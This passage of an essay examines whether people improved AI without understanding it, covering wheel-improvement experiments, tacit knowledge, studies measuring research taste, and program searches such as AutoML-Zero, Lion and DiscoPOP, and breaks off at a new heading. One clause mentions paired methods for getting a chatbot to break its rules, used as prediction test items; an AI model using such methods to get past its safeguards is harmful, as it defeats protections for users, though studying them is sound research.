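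The Lyon and Gothenburg results make it likely that the participants learned something, but they don't show that understanding caused the improvement. Somebody who inherits a fast wheel has a good example to learn from, so better wheels may have produced better theories. In Gothenburg, everyone after the first person in a chain also read the previous person's theory before writing their own, so copying alone could have raised the grades. The direction of causation matters for step 3, because if understanding is only a by-product of improvement, improvement doesn't require it.

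### Bows that nobody fully understands

Wheels in a laboratory are a poor substitute for tools that people depend on, so Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived for several months with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, whose men get most of their meat by hunting with bows. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes the study, which they published with Boyd. They interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged between 15 and 77 in five camps about how small changes to a bow would affect it. For example, they asked whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow were harder to draw, or if the string sat further from the wood. They then compared the answers with the findings of engineering research.

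The Hadza bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no small group of experts seemed to understand the bow much better than everybody else. Some design choices seemed to follow custom, even though Harris calls the bow an elegant solution to an exceptionally complex problem. But he thinks understanding and copying are compatible explanations of technological progress, since the makers were more likely to understand how some features of the bow worked than others.

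The study shows that people can make an excellent tool, and teach others to make it, while only partly understanding it. It is weaker evidence about how the bow became excellent, because the people who introduced its best features may have understood them and passed on only the design. An automated researcher has to improve on what it inherits, so in this respect its situation is closer to the wheel experiments.

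### What carries over to AI

Historical cases and experiments both support a modest version of step 3, that people can improve a technology without being able to explain fully why it works. But in most of these cases, people knew something relevant. Watt measured heat, Durand and Lesley knew how to scale up a model, and even the students in Lille had useful intuitions about wheels.

The wheel task is also much easier than machine learning. It has four settings, and a student learned the result of each attempt within about half a minute. Derex's group thought that having so few settings made their test cautious, since people should find a simple device easier to understand than a bow. But a simple device is also easier to improve without understanding. If a quarter of the positions on each spoke were good, one random wheel in 256 would have all four weights in good places. With 20 such settings,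 it would be about one in a trillion. People can avoid searching at random by keeping one small improvement and looking for the next, as long as each improvement shows up in the score. In machine learning, random variation between runs can easily hide a small gain, and a full-scale test may take months.

None of the wheel experiments can settle whether progress without explanation eventually stalls. The chains ended after five people and 25 attempts, when the students in Lille were already running out of faster wheels to find. Mokyr's claim is about what happens over generations, when people have used up the easy improvements to one design and need another.

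## What do experienced researchers know that they cannot state?

The students in the wheel experiments started with useful intuitions, and people who build neural networks may have much better ones. Rahimi attributed LeCun's skill to having run more experiments than almost anyone, and called such people "a rare breed". If he was right, step 2 of the argument from practice could be true but misleading. People did improve AI largely without theory, but they ran only a tiny fraction of the possible trials, and their experience helped them choose which ones to run.

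### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi also used the example of a cyclist, who steers towards the side she is falling to. At half the speed, she must turn four times as tightly for the same lean. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

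The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists relied on tacit knowledge to build lasers. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins reported in 1974 that no laboratory had built a working laser from written information alone, or with advice from a go-between who had never built one. The successful laboratories had all been in personal contact with people who had a working laser, though even this didn't guarantee success.

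One detail that mattered was the length of certain wires in the laser's circuit. Circuit diagrams don't show lengths, and a physicist could copy a working laser, short wires included, without realising that the wires had to be short. Once somebody noticed, physicists could write it down. In asking for simple experiments and simple theorems, Rahimi assumes that much of what good builders know can also be written down once somebody notices it. If it is more like knowing how to ride a bicycle, newcomers will have to run many experiments of their own.

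Machine learning has partly solved the laser builders' problem by sharing code. A program contains every setting, including those its author never noticed were important, so others can rerun it without meeting her. But it doesn't show which experiments she decided against, or why.

### The value of research taste

Researchers call skill at making such choices research taste. Suppose that 1 idea in 100 works. A researcher who picks ideas at random needs 100 trials per success on average. If taste raises the rate to 1 in 20, she needs an average of 20, which at one trial a day saves her more than two and a half months per success. Taste also raises her chance of at least one success in 60 trials from 45% to 95%.

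A researcher can improve her odds about fivefold without perfect judgement. Suppose she looks through 10,000 ideas, of which 100 would work. She keeps 80 of the good ones and rejects 85% of the bad ones, which leaves 1,485 bad ideas. Of the 1,565 ideas she then tests, 80 succeed, or about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 100 if she tested them all. She also throws away 20 good ideas, so she has to think of 125 ideas per success instead of 100. That is a good exchange when testing an idea takes much more time or compute than thinking of it, as it does for an automated researcher that can write thousands of proposals in a day.

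An experiment can be useful even if the idea fails, so taste involves more than picking ideas that will work. The forum post *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes how many experiments people run from how much general insight they draw from each one and how well they explore. A researcher who is already 99% sure of a result learns little by confirming it. By the standard measure of information, such an experiment yields 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if the two possible results are equally likely.

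Forecasters of AI progress often treat taste as a multiplier. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* explains that models with good taste can learn more from less computing because they pick the right experiments. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* likewise thought AI systems could get significantly more insight from limited computing, for example by prioritizing better and stopping experiments early.

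The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes research taste in its forecast of when AI systems will automate coding and when they will far surpass people at almost all mental work. It calculates the rate of progress by multiplying the rate of experimentation by taste, so doubling either one has the same effect. The model averages taste over everyone in a laboratory, which probably undervalues the few people who choose directions for the rest.

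Once AI systems have automated coding, the forecast depends heavily on how quickly their research taste improves as they become more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), who try to measure such values in *TasteVal*, point out that forecasters had set them by expert judgement. The forecast therefore relied partly on experts' unstated sense of how valuable their own research taste is.

### Guessing which idea will win

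If experienced researchers have a good model of what works, they should often be able to predict which of two ideas will do better. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of them in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The team took pairs of methods from recent papers on language processing, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and wrote descriptions that left out the results. The 25 researchers had to guess which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks.

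Five people with experience of the topic judged each of the 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is no better than chance.

Wen's team also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners, and let it search older papers before answering. This system was right for 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%. That is only seven more than the experts, and coin-tossing would do as well about 4% of the time. The larger test is more convincing. On 1,585 pairs from several areas of AI, each with at least one idea newer than GPT-4.1's training data, the system was right 77% of the time.

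The experts may have taste despite their poor result, because reading two summaries for nine minutes is an unusual way to use it. A researcher normally sees each result before choosing the next experiment, and Rahimi's praise of LeCun was about building systems, not judging other people's papers.

Experts may also know which of their predictions to trust, even when most are wrong. *SciPredict* (2026) asked specialists in the natural sciences to predict the results of experiments in their own fields. They were right about 20% of the time, and AI models scored between 14% and 26%. But the specialists were well calibrated, meaning they had a good sense of when they would be right. A researcher can use this sense to identify the results she can't predict and run those experiments.

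### Ratings before and after the work

Researchers also rate ideas when they review grant proposals or decide what to work on. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such ratings by having people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each, and each wrote a short paper. Other experts had already scored the proposals, and 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

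| | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ones, but most of the difference comes from where the scores started. On effectiveness, the AI ideas began 1.17 points ahead and ended 0.66 points behind. When scores are averaged by idea, that final gap is small enough to be chance. The results are better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI proposals than that people have taste the model lacked.

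Within each group, the reviewers' early scores barely predicted which ideas would work. The correlation between the effectiveness scores for the proposals and those for the finished papers was 0.02 among the human ideas and 0.17 among the AI ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. With so few ideas, the data are still compatible with a true correlation of 0.4 for effectiveness.

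Si and colleagues found a likely reason in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI proposals also tended to include impractical plans. Six called for human evaluations that the researchers had to replace with automatic ones, although leaving these six out didn't change the main result.

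Neither study measures how well people choose among their own ideas. The experts who wrote the human proposals may have first rejected several others, which nobody tested. Still, both studies are evidence against the belief that an experienced researcher can reliably recognize a good idea from a written description.

### Learning taste from records

The fine-tuned system's success suggests that models can learn some of this skill from the published record. Models that weren't fine-tuned did little better than chance in the same test, even when they could search the literature. But the records alone weren't enough. When Wen's team fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs, its accuracy rose only from 45% to about 54%. They suspect GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research.

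A much smaller model can learn to do this too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. The model picked the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

But it did worse on newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where its best version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. A model got credit for a pair only if it picked the correct winner both before and after the researchers swapped the order of the ideas. Tossing a coin each time would score 25%, but choosing arbitrarily and keeping the same choice after the swap would score 50%. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the model's skill carried over to these fields. The model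 scored 67.5% on pairs from Wen's team.

Like Polanyi's cyclist, who does the right thing but can't explain it, these models seem to pick winners better than they can explain their choices. GPT-4.1 reached 77% when Wen's team trained it to name the winner directly, but only 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. Wen's team think the reasoning was poor because GPT-4.1 had written the training examples itself. Mule and colleagues trained versions that reasoned first and still scored 71–73%, but the stated reasons were often bad. One version wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. During training, another stopped giving reasons.

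Records of complete experiments may teach more than published successes. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model on records of machine learning programs and the results of running them. The model predicted these results better than much larger models without this training. Looking up the record of a similar program was a poor substitute, because one changed line can cause a different error. The model must therefore have learned something more general than a list of past cases.

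Newer general models can do some of this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three AI models proposed and carried out 288 ideas for changing programs on eight small prediction tasks, and five models predicted the new scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the actual results.

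Under a simple statistical assumption, picking the idea with the highest prediction gives √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from always picking the best idea. The real figure for choosing experiments may be lower. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the data would cover both directions, and an idea that its proposer expects to fail may be easier to recognise than one its proposer hopes will work. All five models also underestimated the size of large changes, which researchers most want to find. The team ran each idea only once and did not test human experts.

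### Taste measured by results

TasteVal compares people and AI models on tasks closer to real research. In each of its eight tasks, a person or model works on a problem such as choosing training data for a language model. The participant describes an experiment, a fixed AI system writes and runs the code, and the participant reads the results and decides what to try next, until the experiments have used 40 hours on one processor. Because the same system writes the code for every participant, differences in the final score should mostly reflect how well participants choose and interpret experiments.

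Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, several of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model's multiplier on that task is 2. They averaged these figures over six runs per task and over all tasks.

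By this measure, the experts were much more skilled than earlier models. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the best experts needed about 7% of its computing to match its final score. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. But the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, doubled about every 15 months in both periods.

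People still did some things better than Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. The experts usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable bundled several training runs together and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. These habits of the experts are easy to write down, so this part of their skill need not stay tacit.

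The tasks also give the researcher a quick, reliable score, which real projects often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Success also did not require much originality. An AI model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, and it found none among the human submissions either.

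Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model. The model's usual settings give a 51% chance that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Using the measured rate raises this to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, that it also holds in much larger experiments, and that skill at choosing problems, which they didn't test, improves just as fast.

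### Understanding, pattern-matching or luck

Some of what looks like taste may be survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 researchers each make five risky bets, and every bet has a 20% chance of success regardless of who makes it. About seven researchers will succeed in at least four of their bets. Colleagues will remember those seven for their judgement, even though it was no better than anyone else's.

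Wen's team also reported a "ceiling" of 60% for human performance, which is how often the expert predictions were right when only the most accurate of the five experts on each topic was counted. But the team picked these experts using the same pairs, and there were only about nine pairs per topic. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the most accurate of them would on average be right about 69% of the time. The 60% therefore gives no reason to think that any of the experts had special taste in this test.

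Luck is unlikely to explain everything that looks like taste. Choosing the best human attempt afterwards inflates the experts' results in TasteVal too, but they had only about three attempts per task, which is probably too few to explain a fourteenfold lead over o1. Luck also can't easily explain how a trained system picked the winner in 77% of more than 1,500 new pairs. If taste were mostly luck, automated researchers would lose little by lacking it, and the argument from practice would be stronger, because progress really would have come from making many guesses.

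That result supports the view that taste is pattern-matching, which a model can learn from records. If so, automated researchers could acquire it without spending a career gaining experience. Records of failed experiments would help them most. People seldom publish these, but an AI company can keep records of every run. Automated researchers' taste would be least reliable where there are few records, such as for a new kind of network, and the weak results outside language processing point to this risk.

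Taste could also be unstated understanding. Somebody who has seen hundreds of training runs fail may have learned which parts of a network matter and how they affect each other, without ever putting it into words. Knowing which parts matter would be the second of the four grades of understanding. In that case people had at least some understanding of AI when they improved it, so step 3 of the argument doesn't follow from their success. An automated researcher would need similar knowledge, though it might not need to be able to explain it.

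Pattern-matching and understanding are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, and they may differ only in degree. The best available test is whether a researcher's or model's judgement remains accurate when the problem changes. So far, models have only partly passed this test, and nobody has given human experts a comparable one.

Knowledge that can't be put into words is also easier to pass between automated researchers than it was between Collins's laser builders, who had to learn from one another through visits and conversations. Once a model has learned to judge experiments, its developer can make thousands of copies with the same ability, including any part of it that the model can't explain.

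Giving a model taste in choosing problems will be harder. A researcher may pick a new main direction only five or ten times in a career, and it can take years to find out whether a choice was good. A model would have few records to learn from, and it would be especially hard to tell whether a researcher who chose well was skilled or lucky.

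## Can a program search find new learning algorithms?

Research taste reduces the number of trials a person needs. A program search makes up for a lack of taste with a very large number of trials. A computer generates programs, runs and scores them, then changes the best ones and repeats. The changes can be random, in which case nobody chooses them for a reason. If such a search produces a better learning algorithm, that is direct evidence for step 3 of the argument from practice, that improving AI doesn't require understanding it. But people design the search, and they can build a good deal of their understanding into it.

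### Searching for an update rule

*Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for new optimizers. A small network called the controller generated each update rule as a short string, which specified two quantities, a function to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. The quantities included the gradient g, its running average m, the signs of both, and a complete Adam step. The team gave the controller only part of this list at a time, which kept the number of possible rules between a million and 100 billion.

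Each rule then trained a two-layer image network for five passes through the training data, which took less than ten minutes. The controller's reward was the network's accuracy on a holdout set, and the controller learned to write rules that produced higher accuracy.

The controller often produced the expression sign(g) × sign(m), which is 1 if the current gradient points the same way as its recent average and −1 if it doesn't. Two of the resulting optimizers use this expression to scale the gradient. PowerSign multiplies the gradient by e (about 2.72) when the signs agree and by 1/e (about 0.37) when they disagree, while AddSign multiplies it by 2 when they agree and by 0 when they disagree. Rules from the search improved a larger image network's accuracy by up to 0.4 points and also helped Google's translation system.

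### AutoML-Zero

Bello's team took gradients and neural networks for granted. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, tried to evolve a whole learning algorithm without assuming either. Their programs have three functions, which all start out empty:

- Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values.
- Predict reads an example and writes down a prediction.
- Learn runs after each prediction in training. It can read the correct answer and change the memory.

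Each instruction applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices in the memory. The team chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition and sine, and left out derivatives.

The search keeps a population of programs. In each cycle it deletes the oldest one, draws ten at random, copies the best of the ten and usually mutates the copy. A mutation inserts or removes an instruction, replaces all the instructions in one function, or changes one detail of an instruction. To score a program, the search trains it on small images from two categories, such as cats and trucks, and measures its accuracy on new images. The score is the median accuracy over several such pairs of categories.

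Almost all random programs are useless. In one test, programs only had to fit a linear formula, and the researchers had already fixed the programs' length and removed every unnecessary operation. Even so, one random program in ten million did as well as a standard solution. Evolutionary search found solutions five times as often because it could build on partial successes, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

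In another experiment, the correct answers came from two-layer neural networks with random weights. Evolution produced a program that computed a two-layer network's output and trained both layers by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients layer by layer. Real's team had limited this search to operations that a two-layer network uses. The evolved program was slightly wrong because it updated the second layer according to whether each unit was active and ignored how active it was.

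The team then allowed all the operations and started again from empty programs. The best program scored 84.1% on full-sized images, compared with 82.2% for a carefully tuned two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled its gradients to a fixed length and combined the weights from every step of training. Researchers already knew versions of all three techniques. Beating a two-layer network was no practical advance by 2020, and the programs could not express convolution or batch normalization.

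When the task had ten image categories, 24 of 30 runs of evolution produced a program that calculated its learning rate from the average of its own weights. None of the 30 control runs did. Real and his co-authors wrote that they did not know why.

Researchers had to do a lot of work before the evolved programs were usable outside the search tasks. For instance, a program might set its learning rate by multiplying two vectors that happened to give a good value on those tasks. The researchers had to spot such lines and replace them with numbers they could tune. They also tested which pieces of code mattered by removing them from evolved programs and inserting them into simpler ones.

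### How the Lion search worked

Some of the same researchers then looked for an optimizer that would help with full-sized models (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*). Every program in their population of 1,000 began as a copy of AdamW, whereas the earlier search had started from nothing. Each program received the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two memory slots, and could use about 45 common mathematical functions. Mutations inserted, deleted or altered single statements.

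The warm start from AdamW was important. In a separate test, the team tried more than two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW. Evolution from AdamW also beat a search that changed only AdamW's constants, even when that search used four times as much compute, so the improvement came from the program's structure as well as from tuning.

Each trial trained a tiny vision or language model for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU processors. A single search used 100 processors for three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. About 90% were written differently from earlier programs but did the same thing, so only 20,000 to 30,000 had to run. Including repeat searches, the project took about 3,000 processor-days.

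The target models needed over 10,000 times as much computation as these trials. Chen's team found that results on a task 500 times larger than the proxy could start getting worse while the proxy score kept rising. They therefore filtered the candidates in stages: a program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the proxy before they tried it on one a hundred times larger.

The winning program had 21 lines. Software removed those that didn't affect the output, which left 12, and people reduced these to six. They recognised that m divided by √(m²) is the sign of m. They deleted an arcsine and a clipping step after checking that results did not get worse, and merged two averaging steps into one.

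The merger changed the algorithm more than it seems to. The program's two constants were about 0.9 and 1.109, and together they act like a single average that keeps 99.8% of its old value at each step. Chen and his co-authors rounded the second constant to 1.1, which lowers that share to 99%. An average that keeps a share β of its old value covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, so the rounding shortened the span from about 560 gradients to 100. For language models they shortened it again, to 50.

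### One step of Lion

The team named the result Lion, for "evolved sign momentum". It keeps one running average of past gradients, m, and updates each parameter θ as follows:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t$$

Here g is the current gradient, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99.

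Suppose a weight is 0.5, with m = 0.02, a new gradient of −0.3, η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The mixture c is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012, whose sign is −1. Adding the weight decay gives −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Subtracting η times this raises the weight by 0.0005 to 0.5005. The average m becomes 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.3) = 0.0168.

A gradient of −30 would have moved the weight by the same amount, because Lion uses only the sign of c. The example also shows why Lion has two constants. The long-term average is still positive, so following its sign would have lowered the weight. Mixing in 10% of the new gradient lets Lion respond to a sudden change while keeping an average that covers about 100 steps.

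Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one average for every parameter instead of two. In one of the team's examples, Lion could train a vision transformer on 8 processors, while AdamW needed at least 16.

### The reported gains

Lion did best on images. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one vision transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%, and in some larger experiments it matched AdamW's results with a third to a fifth of the computing. An image generator trained with Lion reached AdamW's final quality in fewer than half the steps. In the same paper, PowerSign and AddSign scored 77.4% on a smaller transformer, behind AdamW's 78.9% and Lion's 79.5%. The earlier search had found rules that worked better on the small image network it used than on a later design.

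Part of Lion's lead on images may come from the batch size. Chen's team trained these transformers with 4,096 images per batch, the size they found best for Lion, while AdamW did best with 256. The lead also shrank to about 0.7 points when they used strong data augmentation, which means training on distorted copies of the images.

In language modeling, Lion reached the same loss as AdamW up to twice as fast on two small datasets. But on a very large dataset, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, the team found no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. They reported slightly better average scores for Lion on other language tasks, but said perplexity was arguably the more reliable measure.

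### What independent tests found

Other researchers mostly confirmed the disappointing language result. *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested two older kinds of language model. According to a 2025 review, *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, AdamW, Lion and a third optimizer did about equally well in those tests, except on a few tasks where AdamW was clearly ahead. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) found Adam, Lion and Adafactor comparable in models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, though it varied settings one at a time and did not fully tune each optimizer. The 2025 benchmark also included Lion and found no large speedup over AdamW.

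Chen and colleagues claimed, based on evidence from a vision transformer, that Lion was less sensitive to its settings than AdamW. That may not hold everywhere. When Wen and colleagues quadrupled Lion's learning rate from its best value in a 520-million-parameter language model, the loss was 7.82 instead of 3.27, which means training had failed.

*Deconstructing* also raises doubts about how much the search added. Researchers had used the signs of gradients since at least 1993, and a 2018 optimizer called signSGD already had a version that followed the sign of the gradients' running average. In Chen's tests, this simpler rule did clearly worse than Lion. *Deconstructing* later found that it matched the performance and stability of Lion and Adam on language models. If so, researchers had overlooked an existing optimizer that was about as good as Lion for language models.

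*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that arrived at sign-based steps, and counts this as independent support for them. The agreement is weaker evidence because designers tend to include the sign function among the operations their searches can use, as both Bello's and Chen's teams did. This search also scored its candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and the winner's unusually short memory may simply suit short runs, as the paper acknowledges.

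### An explanation after the fact

Chen's team had only an intuition that Lion worked because taking signs adds noise, which discourages the model from memorising its training data. In October 2023, eight months after Lion appeared, Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues in Texas published a mathematical account, *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*. They showed that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

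*Muon is a Nuclear Lion King*, a later note on the theory, gives a short proof of the limit. The sign part of a step changes a weight by at most η, while weight decay shrinks the weight by a fraction ηλ. Therefore

$$|\theta_t| \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,|\theta_{t-1}| + \eta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\theta_t| - \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \le (1-\eta\lambda)\left(|\theta_{t-1}| - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right)$$

If a weight is larger than the limit of 1/λ, the excess shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ at every step. Google used η = 0.0001 and λ = 10 for one vision transformer, which gives a limit of 0.1 and halves any excess within about 700 steps.

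Proving that Lion also reduces the loss was harder. The Texas team constructed a quantity that combines the loss with the running average, and showed that this quantity never rises when the steps are very small. They say they found it by working backwards "with some guesswork", so the theory also came partly from trial and error.

The result describes what Lion does, but not why it would beat AdamW. For the 7.5-billion-parameter language model, Google used λ = 0.01, which puts the limit at 100. Ordinary weights are far smaller than that, so in practice Lion was minimising the usual loss. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) then proved that Lion approaches a solution at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent on batches. By that guarantee, halving the remaining error takes up to 16 times as many steps.

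The theory has helped researchers connect methods. The Texas group had complained that without a theory, people could hardly improve or extend Lion. Their analysis covers a family of optimizers, and *Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* shows that Muon with weight decay belongs to it. Muon limits the strongest direction in each weight matrix, while Lion limits each individual weight. *LionMuon* (2026) combines both kinds of step in one optimizer and analyses it in the same way. This fits Mokyr's view that an explanation makes a technique easier to extend. But nobody needed the theory to discover Lion or to start using it in Google's advertising system.

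### Reinforcement learning rules

In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had automatically discovered a rule for reinforcement learning. People usually decide what a game-playing agent should learn to predict, such as the total reward it can expect from its current position. Oh's team also gave their agents outputs with no assigned meaning. A second network received the agents' actions and rewards and set targets for all the outputs. The researchers trained this second network by gradient descent so that agents following its targets would earn more reward.

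The rule learned from 57 Atari games outperformed the leading human-designed rules on those games. It also outperformed them on ProcGen, a collection of games not used in its training.

Oh's rule is a neural network rather than six lines like Lion, and nobody can tell why it works by inspecting it. This makes it stronger evidence for step 3 than Lion is. Even so, its designers kept some familiar predictions among the agents' outputs and used an established, hand-designed method to estimate the gradients for the second network. The search also relied on games, which provide a fast and reliable score.

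### Language models as the source of changes

Random mutations waste most of their trials on hopeless programs. Several newer systems ask a language model for the changes instead.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was built for mathematics. People write a program that solves a problem badly, mark one function in it for improvement and supply code that scores the result. The language model repeatedly writes new versions of that function, each based on a couple of the best so far. After around a million attempts, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, where the previous record was 496. On a related problem, the researchers read one of the winning programs, noticed a symmetry in its solution and restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, which gave a better result. They could do this only because they could understand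 the program.

DiscoPOP, by Chris Lu, Samuel Holt and colleagues (2024), applied a similar method to training language models on human preferences. The data are pairs of answers, of which people preferred one. Let x measure how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this training. A standard loss is log(1 + e⁻ˣ), which falls steadily as x rises. The researchers showed GPT-4 several known losses with their scores and asked for new ones. After about 100 proposals, the best was a blend of the standard loss with an exponential one:

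$$L(x) = (1-s)\,\log(1+e^{-x}) + s\,e^{-x}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/0.05}}$$

This formula rises from 0.79 at x = −0.1 to 0.85 at x = 0 and peaks at about 0.88 near x = 0.07 before falling again. Training starts at x = 0, where the slope has the strange effect of first pushing the model towards the answer people liked less. Few theorists would have proposed such a loss, yet it matched or beat the standard one on several tasks. Lu's team could only guess at how the slope might help. Their result is good evidence that a useful method can be found without an explanation of why it works, although GPT-4 built this one from two losses that people already knew.

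AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change much longer programs. Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the routine previously took up about 5% of it.

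These are real savings at Google's scale, but the faster routine only computes the same products in less time. It doesn't change how the model learns, so it is not a new learning algorithm. Because the products stay the same, a computer can check the answers and time the code without training a large model, which also made the routine a convenient target for a program search.

### What people supplied

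The table lists the human contribution to each search.

| Search | Operations | Starting program | Test tasks | Score | Work on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural optimizer search | gradients, averages, signs, Adam steps | none | small image network | accuracy | retested the best rules on a larger network |
| AutoML-Zero | 65 from school mathematics | empty | pairs of image categories | accuracy | untangled constants, tested pieces of code |
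| Lion | about 45 functions | AdamW | tiny vision and language models | accuracy or perplexity | filtered candidates, simplified and rounded the winner |
| Oh's reinforcement learning rule | design of both networks | untrained network | video games | reward | analysed it but left it as a network |
| FunSearch | ordinary code | weak solution | the problem itself | size of the solution | looked for patterns in the code |
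| DiscoPOP | ordinary code | known losses | training a chat model | grades from another model | tested it on other tasks |
| AlphaEvolve | ordinary code | working program | scheduling, processor routines and others | depends on the task | checked the code before using it |

AutoML-Zero had the least help and produced the least useful result. The search that found Lion began with a strong program, and Lion performed about as well as that program on language models. These searches therefore support a limited form of step 3. Once people have chosen good building blocks and a trustworthy score, they don't need to understand the individual changes that lead to an improvement. But the searches don't show that improvement can continue if nobody understands enough to choose the building blocks, notice when a proxy has become misleading, or tidy up the result.

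Language models need less of this help, probably because they have learned some human understanding from papers and code in which researchers explain what they tried and why. DiscoPOP needed about 100 proposals and a single Lion search ran more than 20,000 programs, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The AlphaEvolve team tested the point more directly. Their results got worse when they removed the background explanation of the problem from the model's instructions, and also when they used a weaker language model. FunSearch seems to have relied less on such knowledge. Its developers found that the model made little use of information about the problem, and they regarded the model mainly as a source of varied programs with an occasional good idea.

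If these searches are efficient because of the model's knowledge, their success is weaker evidence for step 3 than Lion's, because the model's proposals already draw on understanding. It is better evidence for step 4, that automated researchers can do what people did, because an automated researcher based on a language model would start with the same knowledge. Its advantage over random mutation would probably be smaller on a kind of network that nobody had written about.

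## What have AI agents achieved as researchers?

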